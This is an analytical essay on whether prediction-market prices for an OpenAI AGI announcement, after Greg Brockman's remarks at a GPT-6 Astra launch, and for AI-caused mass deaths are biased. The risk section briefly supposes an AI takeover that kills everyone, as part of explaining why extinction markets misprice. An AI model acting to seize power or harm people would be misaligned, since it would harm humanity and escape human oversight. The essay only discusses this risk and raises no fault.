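On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). This complicates the next deadline in a way that no trader in June could have priced precisely.

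Polymarket's rule accepts an announcement by an official representative, and a YES holder could argue that a company's president speaking at a launch clearly qualifies. Brockman told reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Press coverage can also count as evidence, and some of it supports the YES holder's case. A clear example is the headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026).

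A NO holder could answer that Brockman gave an opinion but avoided making an announcement. In Fortune (2026) he says only that it is "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era has begun. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack account quoted by Siegler. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that he also made a prediction about how others will see it, suggesting that people might look back in a couple of years and date the creation of AGI to about this model.

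The two exchanges would decide such a dispute differently. At Kalshi, according to Astral Codex Ten, a staff member with good judgment applies the rules. On Polymarket, owners of the cryptocurrency UMA stake it to vote on the outcome, and those on the losing side lose their stake. A voter therefore has reason to choose the answer she expects most others to choose, even if she thinks the rule supports a different one.

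Brockman's remarks did not settle the Polymarket contract at once. Four days later, Benzinga still ran a headline asking what crypto bettors thought OpenAI would announce before 2027. On 1 December, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an Amazon conference that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reports no claim in that talk that OpenAI had achieved AGI, so it seems that even a boast this strong would not pay YES holders.

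This ambiguity affects how one should judge the June price. A trader could have reasoned that

value of YES = chance of a formal announcement + chance of an ambiguous claim × chance that it counts.

If there is a 5 percent chance of a formal announcement and a 30 percent chance of an ambiguous claim, and such a claim has a one-in-four chance of counting, YES is worth 5 + 7.5 = 12.5 cents. The June price could therefore have been right even if most of it reflected the chance of an ambiguous claim. A sceptic who compared 12 cents with her 5 percent estimate of a formal announcement would then mistake the difference for a large bias.

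If the contract settles NO, a NO share bought at 88 cents in June will have earned almost 14 percent in less than seven months. To judge whether the crowd was too excited about AGI, it would be better to ask whether traders who gave YES about one chance in eight had anticipated a claim as close to qualifying as Brockman's. Someone will probably cite the return as proof instead.

### Why the risk prices are harder to read

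The people most worried about AI have a reason to value a YES share on mass deaths from AI at less than the probability of the catastrophe, so the market's 5 percent price isn't even a rough estimate of that risk. YES holders collect only if half a billion people die and Manifold keeps working. In a comment on the question, Eliezer Yudkowsky noted that in most cases where AI kills that many people, it kills everyone.

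Suppose a committed believer puts the probability of extinction by 2030 at 30 percent, and the probability of a catastrophe that leaves survivors at 1 percent. The share pays her only in the second case, and she can use the money only if she is alive. If she survives, it is worth

0.01 / 0.70 = 1.4 cents.

At a price of 5 cents, she should sell YES, even though she thinks an AI catastrophe is more than six times as likely as the price implies. A moderate who fears engineered pandemics but not extinction might buy from her. The price could then rise when moderates grow more worried and fall when pessimists do.

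The cost of holding a position deters many people who are sure nothing will happen. The LessWrong user Scrooge McDuck complains that prices in Manifold's extinction markets "trade more like opinion polls".

McDuck suggests estimating the risk from bets on smaller disasters instead. Plagues, wars and financial crises tend to follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in size reduces the probability by the same factor. If traders put the chance that AI kills a million people by some date at 4 percent and the chance that it kills 10 million at 2 percent, each tenfold increase would halve the probability. Extending that pattern to 8 billion deaths gives about 0.3 percent. Traders could collect on bets about the smaller disasters, so those prices would be informative.

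The weak step is the last one, extrapolating from small disasters to extinction. Believers in AI risk such as Yudkowsky expect an AI takeover to have different causes from an industrial accident or a misused chatbot, so its probability needn't follow the same trend. If they are right, the risk of extinction could be high even in a world with no small AI disasters, and a market on small disasters would be falsely reassuring.

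Another Manifold question avoids the payoff problem by having experts in 2100 judge what probability people should have assigned in 2023 to AI causing human extinction or something worse before 2075. People who believed in the risk could therefore be proved right even if humanity survives. But if a similar contract paid $1 in real money, a trader who required a return of 4 percent a year would not trade at any price within a range about 94 cents wide.

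Questions about surveys are easier to settle, and the one priced at 69 percent can resolve YES without a disaster. It depends on what AI experts say, so someone who thinks they are badly mistaken could still buy YES. If traders overpriced it, they would be overestimating the experts' pessimism, not necessarily the danger.

Metaculus doesn't provide a clean benchmark for risk either. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, an older summary of Metaculus forecasts, reports a median date between 2035 and 2037 for an AI catastrophe, assuming one happens, and a 50 percent chance that an extreme AI disaster would wipe out most of humanity. Both forecasts are conditional, so comparing either with a price also requires the probability of the disaster it assumes.

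### The case that AGI prices are too high

The best evidence for an upward bias comes from cheap contracts in general. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that buyers of technology longshots lost about 21 percent on average. If buyers of a 12-cent AGI share lost the same percentage on average, the share's true value would be about 9.5 cents. The comparison is loose, but adjusting the price down by 2 or 3 cents seems reasonable.

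Enthusiasts who buy small amounts of YES can also have a disproportionate effect on a low price, since a dollar spent on YES moves it further than a dollar spent on NO. Headlines about new models bring in such buyers from time to time, but the lack of an AGI announcement is not news that would attract NO buyers.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert forecasts provide some support, since OpenAI would have to announce AGI long before most of the experts expect it to exist. This is the weakest part of the case, because a company can claim AGI decades before any system meets the institute's standard. Brockman came close to making that claim in 2026.

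Traders don't have to be committed believers to cause this error. Someone who buys a 12-cent share because it would be fun to own on the day of the announcement also contributes to it. Only the earlier Kalshi price of 65 cents requires believers to explain it, and its later fall is suggestive evidence at best.

### The case that they are too low

Experts who think AGI is distant may be wrong in the same direction as a market full of sceptics. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent AI benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A price above the expert median could therefore mean that traders are reacting faster than experts.

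The April and June prices also came before Astra. Live Science reports that Astra scored 99.9 percent with specialised software and 62.7 percent with the neutral version on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently an AI learns to handle unfamiliar environments. The test's organisers say a perfect score would not prove AGI. But results like these make a claim of AGI easier to defend in public, which may be enough for an announcement contract.

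Believers' own optimism may keep them from buying. Someone who expects AGI soon probably also expects AI shares to do well, so tying up money in a prediction market costs her more than it costs a sceptic. Suppose she puts the chance of an announcement before 2030 at 60 percent and expects 20 percent a year from her other investments. If she counts on waiting until the deadline, YES is worth at most

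0.60 / 1.2^3.7 = 31 cents

to her in April 2026. At 44 cents she won't buy, even though her estimate is 16 points higher than the price. A sceptic who puts the chance at 10 percent and can earn only 4 percent elsewhere values NO at about 78 cents, and would happily pay the 56 or 57 it cost.

If the believer expects an announcement in 2027, 31 cents is too low a value for her share, because she would be paid sooner. But long contracts still put off people who think they have better uses for their money, and AGI believers may be especially likely to think so. This would clearly lower the price, even if believers and sceptics were equally numerous and equally rich. The effect should be much smaller for the contract ending in December 2026, which is one reason two contracts on the same company could be mispriced in opposite directions.

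### The case that the errors have no fixed direction

With so few active traders, whether the price is too high or too low may depend on chance. If a believer keeps an order open this year and a sceptic does so next year, the price can be too high and then too low even if traders as a group have no lasting bias. Kalshi's before-2030 contract fell 21 points between the earliest price quoted here and the one in April 2026, but different traders, or even different kinds of traders, may have set those two prices.

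A researcher with enough settled contracts could tell noise from bias by averaging the pricing errors with and without their signs. If one contract is priced 8 points too high and another 8 points too low, the signed errors average zero, so there is no bias. But the average size of the error is 8 points, so both prices are poor forecasts. In a biased market, most errors would have the same sign. The researcher would have to estimate the errors from groups of contracts with similar prices, because a single outcome doesn't reveal a probability.

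Kalshi's small House markets in 2024 show how inaccurate thinly traded prices can be, but they don't show which way AI prices would be biased. Disputed contract wording is another source of error. A trader may overestimate the chance that OpenAI will use the word "AGI" and underestimate the chance that a loose remark will count. Depending on the contract, these two mistakes can cancel out or add up.

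For the contracts ending in 2026, a small upward bias seems most likely, since longshot buying raises the price of low-priced shares and too little time is left for carrying cost to deter buyers who expect the event to happen. Subtracting 2 or 3 cents would be worthwhile, but changing one's mind about whether a remark like Brockman's counts would shift the estimate more. For 2030, the arguments for a downward and an upward bias are about equally strong. Carrying cost alone could make the 44-cent price wrong by several points in either direction, even before considering who bought the shares.
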